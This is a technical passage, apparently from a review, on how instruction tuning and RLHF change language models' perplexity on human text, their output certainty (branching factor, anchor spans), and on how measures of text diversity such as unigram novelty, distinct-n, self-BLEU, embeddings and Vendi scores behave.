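The tuned models had higher perplexity than their base models in all four groups. The increase on chat text is the most informative, because perplexity there should have fallen if tuning had only moved the models from the style of web pages to the style of chat. One possible explanation is reward training, which moves a model toward responses that score highly, while a chat dataset also contains many responses that would not.

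Li and colleagues then checked whether more next-token training would restore the lost ability. They trained both the base and tuned models on the training portion of each collection and scored them again. The tuned models still did worse, even on instruction and chat data, so the loss is not easy to undo. But the tuned models started further behind and got the same amount of extra training, so a longer run might have closed the gap.

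Perplexity depends on how much probability the right token gets, so it can rise even if the model still ranks the candidates in the right order. The Shannon Game gives the model a passage and counts the wrong tokens it ranks above the right one. Changing the temperature doesn't affect this score because it doesn't change the order. Li and colleagues used LAMBADA, a set of narrative passages where the model has to predict the final word.

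| Llama 2 model | Exact matches | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 68.4% | 7.6 |
| 7B RLHF | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| 70B base | 67.6% | 6.2 |
| 70B RLHF | 66.5% | 8.6 |

The tuned models ranked the right word lower at both sizes, so tuning did more than sharpen or flatten the probabilities. At 70 billion parameters, the share of exact matches fell by only one point, which is about the difference between the two base models, where the smaller one did better. The average number of wrong guesses still rose by 40%, which suggests that the large tuned model finds the right word about as often as before but ranks it lower when it misses.

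After tuning, the model's weights may still contain the information even if the model puts a different kind of continuation first, so a worse ranking does not prove that tuning erased knowledge. The test also covers only one model family and one dataset.

### Human text and newer models

Comparable measurements for models released in 2025 and 2026 seem to be scarce, and the clearest recent figures are for slightly older models. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) measured perplexity on about 80 million words from Dolma, an open collection of web pages, code, books, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles. Perplexity per word rose from 9.86 for the Llama 2 7B base model to 13.91 for its chat version, and from 9.80 for the OLMo 2 7B base model to 12.76 for its DPO version. The 13B base models scored 8.77 (Llama 2) and 8.76 (OLMo 2). Measured in nats, the increase from tuning was two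 to three times as large as the decrease from nearly doubling the model's size.

To find the kinds of text behind such averages, *BehaviorBox* groups words that one model consistently predicted better than another. It forms the groups using a numerical representation of each word in context, combined with the probabilities that the two models gave the word. Tjuatja and Neubig found that the tuned models predicted better than their base models in some groups related to dialogue and conversation. This is compatible with the higher perplexity on whole chat datasets, because a model can improve on some conversational phrases and still do worse on average.

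*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) covers newer models, including 11 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Each model read a published short story up to a certain sentence and wrote its own version of the next sentence, with the same number of tokens as the author's. It then scored both sentences. Sui used a temperature of 1, no nucleus cutoff and no chat template. The stories came from *The New Yorker* and from Tell-Me-A-Story, a set that professionals wrote in workshops.

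The main result is the ratio of the perplexity of the author's sentence to that of the model's own. Tuning could raise this ratio by making human text harder to predict, by making the model's own text easier to predict, or by both. Multiplying the ratio by the model's perplexity on its own sentences gives a rough estimate of human-text perplexity. The last column shows how much that estimate changes for the *New Yorker* stories:

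| Model | Ratio, base → tuned | Own perplexity, base → tuned | Estimated change in human-text perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.67 → 6.26 | 3.03 → 2.48 | +40% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 3.66 → 4.38 | 2.91 → 2.67 | +10% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 3.38 → 3.71 | 2.82 → 2.64 | +3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 4.10 → 8.55 | 3.21 → 2.48 | +61% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 3.52 → 5.88 | 2.98 → 2.41 | +35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.65 → 3.81 | 3.01 → 3.35 | +16% |
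| Qwen3 4B | 4.16 → 7.58 | 3.27 → 2.43 | +35% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3.32 → 3.32 | 2.87 → 3.00 | +5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.99 → 9.11 | 3.14 → 2.14 | +56% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.58 → 6.51 | 3.04 → 2.26 | +35% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.81 → 6.81 | 2.69 → 2.10 | +40% |

The estimate rises for all 11 pairs, and it also rises on the workshop stories. Perplexity on the models' own sentences fell for nine of the 11, so most of these newer models show the same pattern as Llama 2.

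Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small are exceptions whose ratios barely changed, and Sui concludes that the harm from tuning "is not inevitable". The ratio for Llama 3.1 8B is misleading because perplexity rose on both kinds of text, which kept the ratio almost level. A missing chat template may have contributed to the rise, since a tuned model that continues a story without one is working outside its usual format. Mistral Small is a better example of a model that tuning hardly changed.

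These estimates are crude because each one multiplies two medians, and the product need not equal the median that a direct measurement would give. The software also returned probabilities only for each model's 20 most likely tokens, so Sui assigned a floor value to every other token in the text. Sui also scored the same *New Yorker* sentences directly with the tuned Llama 3.1 8B and found a median perplexity of 22.5, while the multiplication gives 12.8. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than its size, and increases of 3% or 5% are too small to count as evidence of a rise.

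Research on model compression is another source of perplexities for tuned models, because it often uses perplexity to check whether compression has damaged a model. *Float8@2bits* (Putzky, Genzel et al., 2026) reports perplexity on C4 and on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, for models that include base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1. However, "Base" in its tables means the uncompressed version of a model, which may itself be instruction-tuned, so anyone comparing these rows needs to check which checkpoint each one describes.

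### The models' own text

Tuned models put far more probability on the most probable token than base models do when generating text. Li and colleagues gave Llama 2 models the openings of documents from 11 datasets, sampled continuations at $p=0.9$, and recorded the probabilities at each step. After RLHF, the most probable token had an average probability of nearly 0.9. In the base models, the average was well below 0.7 on both human text and their own.

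Li and colleagues also counted the tokens with a probability above $10^{-8}$ at each step. The RLHF models had far fewer such tokens than the base models on their own text, but slightly more on human text. Tuning therefore made predictions much more concentrated on the models' own text and slightly less concentrated on human text, rather than lowering the temperature everywhere. This fits the Shannon Game result, which a change of temperature also cannot explain.

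Lower output variety does not fully explain the RLHF model's certainty. Li and colleagues adjusted the sampling so that the 70B base and RLHF models produced about the same share of distinct word sequences. The base model was still less certain, even about text it produced by always choosing its most probable token.

### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, express this certainty as a branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens during generation. They define it in four steps:

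1. At each position $t$, take the distribution from which the sampler actually draws, after any nucleus cutoff, and compute its entropy.
2. Add these entropies along a response of $N$ tokens, and average the sum over the responses that the model could give to the prompt $x$. The result is the entropy of the whole response, $H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)$.
3. Exponentiate it. $\exp(H)$ is the effective number of responses, meaning the number of equally likely responses that would have the same entropy.
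4. Imagine a tree that splits into $B$ branches at every step. After $N$ steps it has $B^N$ ends. Setting $B^N=\exp(H)$ gives

$$B=\exp\left(\frac{H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)}{N}\right)$$

If a model chooses between two equally likely tokens at each of three steps, it can give eight responses, and $B=2$.

Averaging over every possible response is infeasible, so Yang and colleagues sample 50 per prompt. They compute the entropy at every step for short responses and use the average surprise of the sampled tokens for long ones. The expected surprise at each step equals the entropy, so the random differences between them average out as the response gets longer. For long responses, the branching factor is therefore nearly equal to self-perplexity computed on the sampler's probabilities instead of the model's full distribution. With few samples, the estimated branching factor is too low because rare branches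 with many options seldom appear. Yang and colleagues therefore treat their absolute values as lower bounds and trust ratios between a base model and its tuned version more. Those ratios also avoid comparing models with different tokenizers.

Tuning typically made the branching factor two to five times smaller across tasks that included writing stories and news, answering exam questions, writing under constraints and continuing random characters. The branching factor dropped most at the start of the response, where it could fall from about 12 to 1.2. In the Llama models, Yang and colleagues also compared the effect of tuning with the effects of model size, model generation and prompt complexity. Tuning had the largest effect on every task and made up roughly 80% or more of the combined effect.

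When the branching factor is low, the sampler has few likely tokens to choose from, so its settings matter less. On science and mathematics exam questions, switching from cautious settings ($T=0.6$, $p=0.9$) to the full distribution lowered the accuracy of the Llama 3 70B base model from 78.0% to 63.5%, but that of its tuned version only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The tuned version of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, dropped further, from 63.0% to 50.5%.

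The branching factor usually declines along a response, in both base and tuned models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a response with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped at the replacement and then fell again in both kinds of model. They conclude that a model's output tends to narrow as it reads more of its own text, whatever its training, and that tuning lowers the starting level and makes the early decline steeper. Unexpected news in the middle of a task, such as an event that spoiled part of a plan, also raised the branching factor, but less in heavily tuned models.

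This decline seems to contradict Cao and colleagues' finding that base models' entropy rises as a text gets longer. The sampler may explain the difference. Cao and colleagues attribute the rise to rare tokens, and the nucleus cutoff of 0.9 in the branching-factor experiments removes most of those tokens. Any report that entropy rises or falls along a response therefore needs to include the sampling settings.

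Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor on story writing after each training stage, for models whose checkpoints were available. In OLMo 2 7B, supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 42% and DPO by 21%. In the 13B version, supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 15% and DPO by 26%. In another open training pipeline, supervised fine-tuning lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or reinforcement learning then lowered it to about 2.17. Supervised fine-tuning thus also makes models more certain, and in two of these three cases it had a larger effect than reward training.

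Yang and colleagues suspect that tuning mostly steers a model toward low-diversity continuations that the base model can already produce. They had a 70B base model generate text, with a tuned 8B model supplying a single word whenever the base model's top token had a low probability. Most of these substitutions came early, and the branching factor soon fell. A few words can therefore have a large effect, though part of the drop may come from the design, because the tuned model intervenes where the base model is least certain.

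The branching factor is a single number, so it cannot show how the choices are spread across steps. Over two steps, a model that chooses among four tokens and then has no choice has the same branching factor as a model that chooses between two tokens twice. The measure also counts two wordings of the same idea as different branches.

### Anchor spans and the planning hypothesis

Li and colleagues propose that tuned models write long responses around a kind of outline. The outline consists of what they call anchor spans, which are passages that recur word for word and in the same order across many responses to one prompt. The text between these spans differs from one response to the next.

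To look for such passages, they sampled 100 responses to each of 80 prompts, such as one asking for the main differences between Python and JavaScript. They used $p=0.9$ for the RLHF models and $p=0.7$ for the base models, which made the variety of short word sequences roughly similar. For the 70B models, 44% of four-token sequences were distinct after RLHF, compared with 49% in the base model. The base model's figure would have been 81% at $p=0.9$, so using a lower $p$ for it made the comparison a stricter test of the hypothesis.

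The RLHF responses still shared far more long passages. On average, the most common ten-token sequence for a prompt appeared in 60% of the responses, and about a quarter shared a sequence of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence. These counts miss passages that differ by a word and ignore the order of passages, so Li and colleagues aligned all 100 responses with MAFFT, a program biologists use to find matching regions in DNA and proteins despite insertions and deletions. The RLHF responses overlapped more at every position, and most at the beginning and the end, so responses that had diverged in the middle converged again.

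They define an anchor span as a passage of at least 30 characters that occurs at the same aligned position in at least 20% of the responses. The diagrams of the RLHF responses show several such spans in a fixed order. The base model's responses to the same prompts had no comparable structure.

Repeated passages show that the responses have a common structure. Li and colleagues used linear probes to investigate whether the model plans this structure in advance. A linear probe is a simple model trained to read specific information from another model's internal state. Their probes used the 28th of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers to predict tokens one to three positions beyond the next one. The probes did better on the RLHF model's own text than on the base model's own text. But as Li and colleagues acknowledge, less varied text is easier to predict by any method, so this result could occur even if the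 RLHF model does not look further ahead. Probes on the base model also predicted the RLHF model's text better than probes on the RLHF model predicted the base model's text, which fits the idea that the RLHF model writes a narrower selection of what the base model could write.

*One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) gives some support to the idea that tuned models depend on a habitual way of answering. Under small wording constraints, such as a ban on commas or on the word "the", tuned models gave much less comprehensive answers. Answers produced in two passes were comprehensive and obeyed the constraint. Under the base versions of Llama and Mistral, the perplexity of these two-pass answers was only 1.15 and 1.51 times that of unconstrained answers, and lower than that of the poor single-pass answers. The paper concludes that the constrained text was probable enough to write, but that tuned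 models fail to plan it. The comparison used only 20 pairs per model. Length may also have affected it, because the first tokens of an answer are often the hardest to predict and make up a larger share of a short answer.

### Do acting and predicting conflict?

Li and colleagues argue that the trade-off may be fundamental. A prompt almost never settles every detail of a response, so a good predictor of human text must leave many continuations open. Sampling from so many options is risky over long stretches. If each token independently has a probability $\varepsilon$ of leading the text astray, a response of $\ell$ tokens goes astray with a probability of

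$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^{\ell}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1\%$ and 500 tokens, that is already 39%. A model that pursues a goal must be able to rely on its own later steps, so it should favor text whose continuations are predictable. Li and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning, where planning is useless if the next state is random whatever the agent does. They conclude that a model of fixed capacity must give up some ability to predict in order to act well.

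The argument explains why a single response should be predictable once it is under way, but not why 100 responses to the same prompt should share sentences. Suppose a model chose at random among 100 equally good outlines with its first token and then followed the chosen outline exactly. Every response would be fully planned, yet all 100 could differ completely, and the branching factor over 500 tokens would be only about 1.01. In tuned models, however, the branching factor falls most at the start, where variety would do the least harm to a plan. The shared anchor spans must therefore have some further cause, which could be uneven rewards or a uniform style in the training data. Li and colleagues suggest that models return to passages that earned high rewards because exploring is riskier, which is an explanation based on how training works rather than on what planning requires.

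A model could also act in one context and predict in another. The chat template marks where an answer begins, so one network could in principle give predictable answers after that marker and still spread its probabilities widely when it reads a news article. Li and colleagues would reply that capacity is limited, so whatever the network uses for one task is unavailable for the other. If so, larger models should lose less of their ability to predict human text. Sui found some evidence of this. In OLMo 2, tuning raised the ratio of surprise on human sentences to surprise on the model's own by 38% at 7 billion parameters and by 8% at 32 billion. The increase was also smaller in the largest models of the Olmo 3 and Gemma 3 families than in the smallest, although Gemma 3 27B did worse than the 12B version. Developers may tune their large models differently, so size may not be the cause. In the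 Shannon Game, the average number of wrong guesses rose by about 2.4 at both 7 and 70 billion parameters, with no sign of a smaller loss in the larger model.

The perplexity results therefore establish a trade-off for the common tuning methods, though its size varies widely between models. They don't establish that every capable assistant must predict human text poorly. Mistral Small is already close to a counterexample on short stories, and Cao and colleagues proved that a model could lose entropy without getting worse at predicting human text.

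### Why external perplexity misleads

When a model scores its own text, the perplexity is low partly because the text is familiar to it. Using a different model as the scorer removes that advantage. When Sui had four tuned models score their own sentences and human-written ones, the human sentences had 5 to 9 times the perplexity of the models' own. When a fifth model, the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, scored the sentences instead, human text was still less predictable, but the ratio fell to between 1.06 and 1.48.

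Perplexity under an external model can detect a shift toward conventional wording. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) asked three commercial models to rewrite personal narratives and scored the results with GPT-2. The originals had a perplexity of 22.8, compared with 17.7 for the rewrites by GPT-5.4, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rewrites were more typical by GPT-2's standards, but the scores don't measure how similar several rewrites of one story would be.

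Low external perplexity is not a sign of good writing either. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared it with fluency ratings across 48 combinations of a model and a method for pushing its text toward or away from a topic, and found zero correlation. The ratings came from a larger model and agreed substantially with human ratings on a sample. One method made a model repeat "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", and loops like this tend to have low perplexity. Fluent and inventive sentences, such as one that compared a sound to a sock sliding across a drawer, had high perplexity. Many of these methods damage the text badly, so the correlation may be stronger among ordinary responses.

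Length also distorts the score, as Macocco and colleagues point out. The scorer has little context for the first tokens of a text, and in a short answer those tokens make up much of the average. A tuned model that gives a brief answer in varied words can therefore get a higher external perplexity than a base model that keeps repeating the same text, even if the tuned model gives almost the same answer every time.

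## Unigram novelty against the prompt and other measures of diversity

Measuring how much a model's answers to the same question differ requires comparing the answers with each other, which perplexity does not do. The simplest diversity measures count words. One of them, unigram novelty, is the share of single words (unigrams) in a response that do not occur in its prompt. It is easy to compute and explain, but it measures copying from the prompt rather than variety among responses. In the main published comparison of base models with their tuned versions, the tuned models scored higher on unigram novelty.

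### Single responses and pooled responses

Unigram novelty has two versions, which differ in whether repeated words count again. Let $V(x)$ be the set of different words in the prompt $x$, and let the response $y$ have $N$ words, $y_1$ to $y_N$. The every-word version and the different-word version are

$$U_{\text{every}}=\frac{\#\{i:\,y_i\notin V(x)\}}{N},\qquad U_{\text{different}}=\frac{|V(y)\setminus V(x)|}{|V(y)|}$$

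If the prompt is "the fox ran into the dark forest" and capital letters are ignored, the response "The fox ran into the forest" scores 0% on both versions, and "a badger watched from under wet ferns" scores 100% on both. The scores can differ when a response repeats words. "The badger saw the fox and the fox ran" has nine words, three of them new, so it scores 33% on the every-word version. It has six different words, so it scores 50% on the different-word version. Frequent words such as "the" have more weight in the every-word version because it counts every repetition, while the different-word version counts each word once.

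Now suppose a model answers four times and gives the badger sentence each time. The average novelty is still 1. Four unrelated seven-word sentences that share no words with the prompt or with one another also average 1. The plain measure therefore detects copying from the prompt and misses repetition across samples. Pooling the $K$ responses before counting fixes this:

$$U_{\text{pooled}}=\left|\bigcup_{k=1}^{K}V(y_k)\setminus V(x)\right|$$

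The four copies have 7 pooled new words, and the four unrelated sentences have 28. The pooled count grows with the number and length of the responses, so comparing models requires the same amount of text from each. Dividing by the total number of words, 28 in both cases, gives 0.25 and 1.

### Other things that change the score

Seven words drawn at random from a dictionary would almost always score 1, and four such strings would have close to 28 pooled new words, so neither version distinguishes invention from noise. Most diversity measures have this problem. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* that even an untrained model can produce text with high lexical diversity, so they consider diversity meaningful only for text of acceptable quality.

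Unigram novelty also counts synonyms as new and ignores word order. "A vixen dashed through that gloomy woodland" scores 1 against the fox prompt, although it retells the prompt almost exactly. "The forest ran into the dark fox" scores 0 because all its words appear in the prompt, although it means something different.

Length matters in both directions. A response can take at most $|V(x)|$ different words from the prompt, which puts a floor under the different-word version:

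$$U_{\text{different}}\geq 1-\frac{|V(x)|}{|V(y)|}$$

The fox prompt has six different words. A response with 60 different words therefore scores at least 90%, even if it begins by repeating the whole prompt. A long prompt lowers the score, because it contains most of the common words that any English response uses.

The score also depends on how software splits text into words. "Forests" is new after a prompt that contains "forest", unless the software reduces words to their stems or splits off the "s". "The fox ran into the forest" scores 17% instead of 0% if the software treats "The" and "the" as different words. Counting each model's own tokens would give models with different tokenizers different scores for identical text, so the count should use ordinary words and the same splitting rule for every model.

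Chat templates cause a similar problem if their text counts as part of the prompt. A system message that contains the word "a" lowers the badger sentence's novelty from 100% to 86%, and a base model receives no such message. Base and tuned models also often need different instructions. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of story writing, gave base models the phrase "The story is as follows:" and tuned models in chat format the instruction "Write a story". The fairest comparison measures novelty against only the text that both models received.

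### Copying, looping and the results for tuned models

Research on summarization uses the same calculation, the share of n-grams in a summary that do not occur in the article, to distinguish rewriting from copying. Research on dialogue uses the inverse, word overlap, to measure how far speakers adopt each other's vocabulary. Other papers define "novelty" differently. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Smith and Elazar, 2024) compares generated text with a model's training data, and *One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the distance from a response to the nearest of several reference responses.

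Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, applied the different-word version to base and tuned models under the name "token novelty". They took conversations from DailyDialog (everyday dialogues for learners of English), film scripts and interviews on the US radio network NPR. From the sixth turn onward, a model replaced one of the two speakers. The score was the share of different words in the model's reply that did not occur in the turn just before it, so a word copied from an earlier turn counted as new. Blevins and colleagues ran eight base models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the tuned version of each. Averaging their results over the eight models of each kind gives the last two columns:

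| Conversations | Random human turn | Actual human reply | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 79% | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Film scripts | 79% | 76% | 66% | 70% |
| NPR interviews | 59% | 59% | 50% | 63% |

The tuned model scored higher than its base model in all 24 comparisons. (The formula printed in the paper gives the share of words that do recur. The values only make sense as novelty, though, because a random turn scores higher than the actual reply in every dataset.)

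Each model wrote only one reply at each point in a conversation, so higher unigram novelty after tuning does not show that a model's replies to the same prompt would vary more. Blevins and colleagues suggest that a base model continues in the style of its input, while fine-tuning encourages a model to add new information, but the model could add the same information in every reply.

Copying and looping also lower base models' novelty without making their output less varied in other settings. *BARE* (2025), which used models to generate training data, found that the base model's output was more diverse than the tuned model's in every domain but one, where the base model had repeated phrases from the examples in its prompt. *Mind the Gap* reports that base models given a story to complete often produced repetitive text. A loop of prompt words has a novelty of 0, but a loop of new words, such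 as "wet ferns wet ferns wet ferns", has a novelty of 1. The type-token ratio (different words divided by total words) of this second loop is 0.33. Macocco and colleagues computed that ratio for each response and found that it tracked fluency better than external perplexity did.

Blevins and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.4 with $p=0.8$, which may have made these tendencies worse. Settings this low tend to make base models repetitive, so part of the gap in novelty could disappear at a temperature of 1.

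The human columns of the table show how prompt length affects novelty. Turns in the NPR interviews average 48 words, compared with 13 in DailyDialog and 11 in the film scripts. Because long turns share many common words, even a random turn from another interview has a novelty of 59%, almost the same as the actual reply. A novelty score is hard to interpret without a baseline that compares the response with an unrelated prompt.

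*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) reanalyzed the DailyDialog replies with a similarity score that gives common words less weight. By this score, replies from four of the eight tuned models were closer to the preceding turn than those from their base models, and replies from the other four were further from it. The consistent result for novelty may therefore depend largely on common words or on the length of the replies. Sentence embeddings showed that replies from all eight tuned models were closer in meaning to the preceding turn than those from their base models. Blevins and colleagues found that the tuned models also repeated more of the preceding turn's proper nouns. A tuned model can thus stay on the user's topic while using more words that the user did not use.

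Eberstadt's main analysis shows how easily response size can reverse a conclusion. It measured how often a reply reused the grammatical rules of the preceding turn, such as the rule that a noun phrase can consist of an article and a noun. With the amount of grammatical structure held constant, the odds of reuse were 40% lower for tuned models than for base models. Without that control, they were 56% higher. Tuned models' replies contained more grammatical structure, so they also shared more rules with unrelated turns.

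Tuned models can still copy a lot by human standards. In DailyDialog and the film scripts, people used more new words than the tuned models did on average. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) found that, in transcripts of real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages, the models adapted to their users' style much more strongly than people adapt to one another.

### Distinct n-grams and self-BLEU

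Distinct-n compares responses with one another instead of with the prompt. It divides the number of different n-grams in a set of responses by the total number of n-grams. For single words, the four copies of the badger sentence score 7/28, or 0.25, and the four unrelated sentences score 1. These scores equal the pooled novelty per word because none of the sentences shares a word with the prompt. With longer n-grams, distinct-n also detects stock phrases.

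The ratio falls as texts get longer. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) explains that the number of different words grows as a power of the total number of words, with an exponent below 1. If the exponent is 0.7, doubling the text lowers the ratio by 19%, even if the writer's habits stay the same. A tuned model that writes longer answers than its base model will look less diverse for this reason alone.

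There are several corrections. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) divides the number of different n-grams, $D$, by the number expected if all $C$ n-grams had come at random from a vocabulary of size $V$:

$$\mathrm{EAD}=\frac{D}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

The EAD formula assumes that every vocabulary item is equally likely, but some words are far more common than others. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and 1,000 words of text, the expected number of different words is 990, so the adjustment changes the ratio by only 1%. Real text of that length repeats many words, and most of that repetition would still lower its EAD diversity score.

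Using the same amount of text for every model is more reliable. Guo and colleagues draw 40,000 n-grams at random from each model's output. Ten short answers to one prompt contain too few words for that, but researchers can cut every response to the same length, though this ignores the endings. A third option, the moving-average type-token ratio, computes the ratio within a sliding window of fixed size. Guo and colleagues avoid it because a window misses repetitions that are far apart. In a set of responses, these include many of the repetitions between one response and another.

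Self-BLEU measures the overlap between responses. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that compares a text with a reference translation. BLEU is calculated from the share of the text's n-grams, usually of one to four words, that also occur in the reference, with a penalty if the text is too short. Self-BLEU scores each response using the others as references and averages the results, so a high value means low diversity. It detects shared phrases but not shared ideas. It is also unreliable for very short answers, because a one-word answer contains no four-word sequence and some implementations therefore find no overlap between identical answers.

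### Evidence on length

Shaib and colleagues had six instruction-tuned models summarize 500 news articles from each of two datasets. For one dataset, they then calculated how strongly several scores correlated with the number of words produced:

| Score | Strength of correlation with length |
|---|---|
| Compression ratio | 0.87 |
| Distinct n-grams | 0.81 |
| Moving-average type-token ratio | 0.79 |
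| Pairwise similarity by BERTScore | 0.58 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.24 |

The compression ratio is the texts' combined size divided by their size after compression with a standard program, so a high value indicates repetition. BERTScore compares texts through a neural network's representations of their words. Even the moving average, which researchers designed to be independent of length, correlated strongly with length. Self-BLEU correlated least with length, but nearly all of its values were between 0 and 0.05, so it had little room to vary with anything.

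With so few models, the correlations could partly reflect real differences in diversity, since a wordy model may also be repetitive. Comparing full articles with their own first three sentences avoids this problem. Cutting human-written articles to three sentences lowered their compression ratio from 2.62 to 2.37, which made them look more diverse.

Length can also change which model appears least diverse. On the second dataset, StableLM's summaries averaged 109 words and had the highest compression ratio, 2.75. FlanT5's averaged 21 words and had a ratio of 2.67. After Shaib and colleagues cut all outputs to the length of the shortest, StableLM's ratio fell to 2.34 and FlanT5 became the least diverse model, at 2.49. These ratios measure diversity across summaries of different articles rather than among responses to one prompt, but length affects the ratio in the same way.

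### Measures of meaning

Embedding diversity compares the content of responses. An embedding model turns each response into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The score is the average distance between all pairs of the $K$ responses, usually one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$D_{\text{emb}}=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr)$$

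Guo and colleagues halve the average cosine distance between response embeddings so that the result lies between 0 and 1. Replacing words with synonyms hardly changes this score, which is its main advantage over counting words. Its accuracy depends on the embedding model, which may give two stories on the same topic nearly identical embeddings even if their plots differ. Nonsense can also score high because its embeddings may be far apart.

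The average pairwise distance doesn't show how the responses group together. Suppose five of ten responses are copies of one answer and the other five are copies of a completely different one. Of the 45 pairs, 25 have a distance of 1 and the rest have a distance of 0, so the average is 0.56. Ten different responses would have the same average if every pair were 0.56 apart.

The Vendi score tells these two sets apart. It puts the pairwise similarities in a table with ones on the diagonal, divides the table by $K$, and computes its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to one. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

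$$\mathrm{Vendi}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Bigr)$$

The Vendi score ranges from 1 for identical responses to $K$ for $K$ completely dissimilar responses. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) interprets it as an effective number of semantically distinct samples. In the example, the set with two repeated answers scores 2, and the set of ten evenly spaced responses scores 6. Any errors in the similarities affect the score, and its maximum depends on the number of responses.

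Scores based on logical contradiction use a natural language inference classifier, which judges whether one statement implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. One version adds 1 for each pair of responses that contradict each other, subtracts 1 for each pair in which one implies the other, and counts other pairs as 0. These scores detect opposite answers, which embeddings may place close together because the answers share a topic and most of their words. They are less useful for fiction, since a story about a badger and a story about a lighthouse don't contradict each other.

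### Tests against human judgment

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) tested whether diversity measures respond to differences that people recognize. Their three tasks were ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment, and continuing a three-word prompt.

In Tevet and Berant's first test, language models produced sets of ten responses at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. Temperature had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.91 with distinct-n, depending on the task, and 0.69 to 0.81 with human ratings of the sets' diversity. A measure that correlates with temperature more strongly than human ratings do is probably responding to superficial changes, and Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly affects the form of the text.

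The second test separated form from content. A crowd worker wrote five responses to a prompt that differed as much as possible in content. The same worker then chose one of them and rephrased it five times, keeping the meaning but changing the wording. Each measure had to tell the varied sets from the paraphrased ones, which a coin toss would do 50% of the time:

| Measure | Story endings | Replies | Three-word prompts |
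|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| BERTScore | 77% | 74% | 69% |
| Sentence-BERT embeddings | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Human ratings | 95% | 81% | 89% |

The accuracies are somewhat inflated because each measure's cutoff was the one that worked best on these same sets. Embeddings were clearly better than word counts at all three tasks, and for replies they nearly matched human ratings. Every neural measure did substantially worse on a harder set of examples, which Tevet and Berant selected so that distinct-n carried no information.

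Unigram novelty was not part of the test, but one of the published examples shows how it would perform. The question was "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" The varied answers included "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?" The paraphrased ones included "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". The average every-word novelty is 94% for the five varied answers and 96% for the five paraphrases, so this measure wrongly ranks the paraphrases as more diverse. The pooled version ranks the sets correctly, with 21 new words for the varied answers and 15 for the paraphrases. Part of that difference is due to length, since the varied answers total 25 words and the paraphrases 20. Per word, the pooled scores are 0.84 and 0.75.

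In Tevet and Berant's pilot studies, people gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of poor quality, so Tevet and Berant had raters judge quality first and then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. Raters struggled to judge sets of more than ten responses. Rating a whole set at once tracked temperature better than averaging similarity ratings for each pair, and it cost a third as much.

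### Diversity as surprise in context

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, use a language model to find similarities that neither word counts nor embeddings may detect. Their reasoning is that if a set of responses is repetitive, reading some of them makes the next one easier to predict. The calculation has four steps:

1. Give a fixed base model $s$ the prompt $x$ and all the responses in a random order.
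2. Record the surprise of each response given the earlier ones, divided by its length in bytes. Average over many random orders to get a curve $a_1,\dots,a_n$:
$$a_k=-\frac{\log_2 s(y_k\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})}{\text{bytes in }y_k}$$
3. Score each response separately, with only the prompt before it, and average the surprise per byte to get $\bar h$. The coherence is $C=2^{-\bar h}$, which is low for nonsense.
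4. Multiply the coherence by the last point on the curve: $D=C\times a_n$.

The curve drops almost to zero after the first response if a model repeats one answer, and stays nearly flat if the responses have little in common. The coherence term is meant to penalize random text, which also gives a flat curve.

The penalty does not always work as intended. Khoriaty and colleagues built artificial sets of ten responses and scored them with the small model GPT-2 and the larger Qwen2.5-3B. Pure noise scored 0.04 to 0.05, and variations on one answer scored about 0.1. With GPT-2, a set with three kinds of coherent answer scored 0.26 and a scrambled version scored 0.19. Qwen reversed the order, giving the coherent set 0.19 and the scrambled one 0.29. They attribute this partly to the larger model recognizing three recurring answers among the ten, which lowers the end of the curve. They recommend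 reporting the whole curve in such cases.

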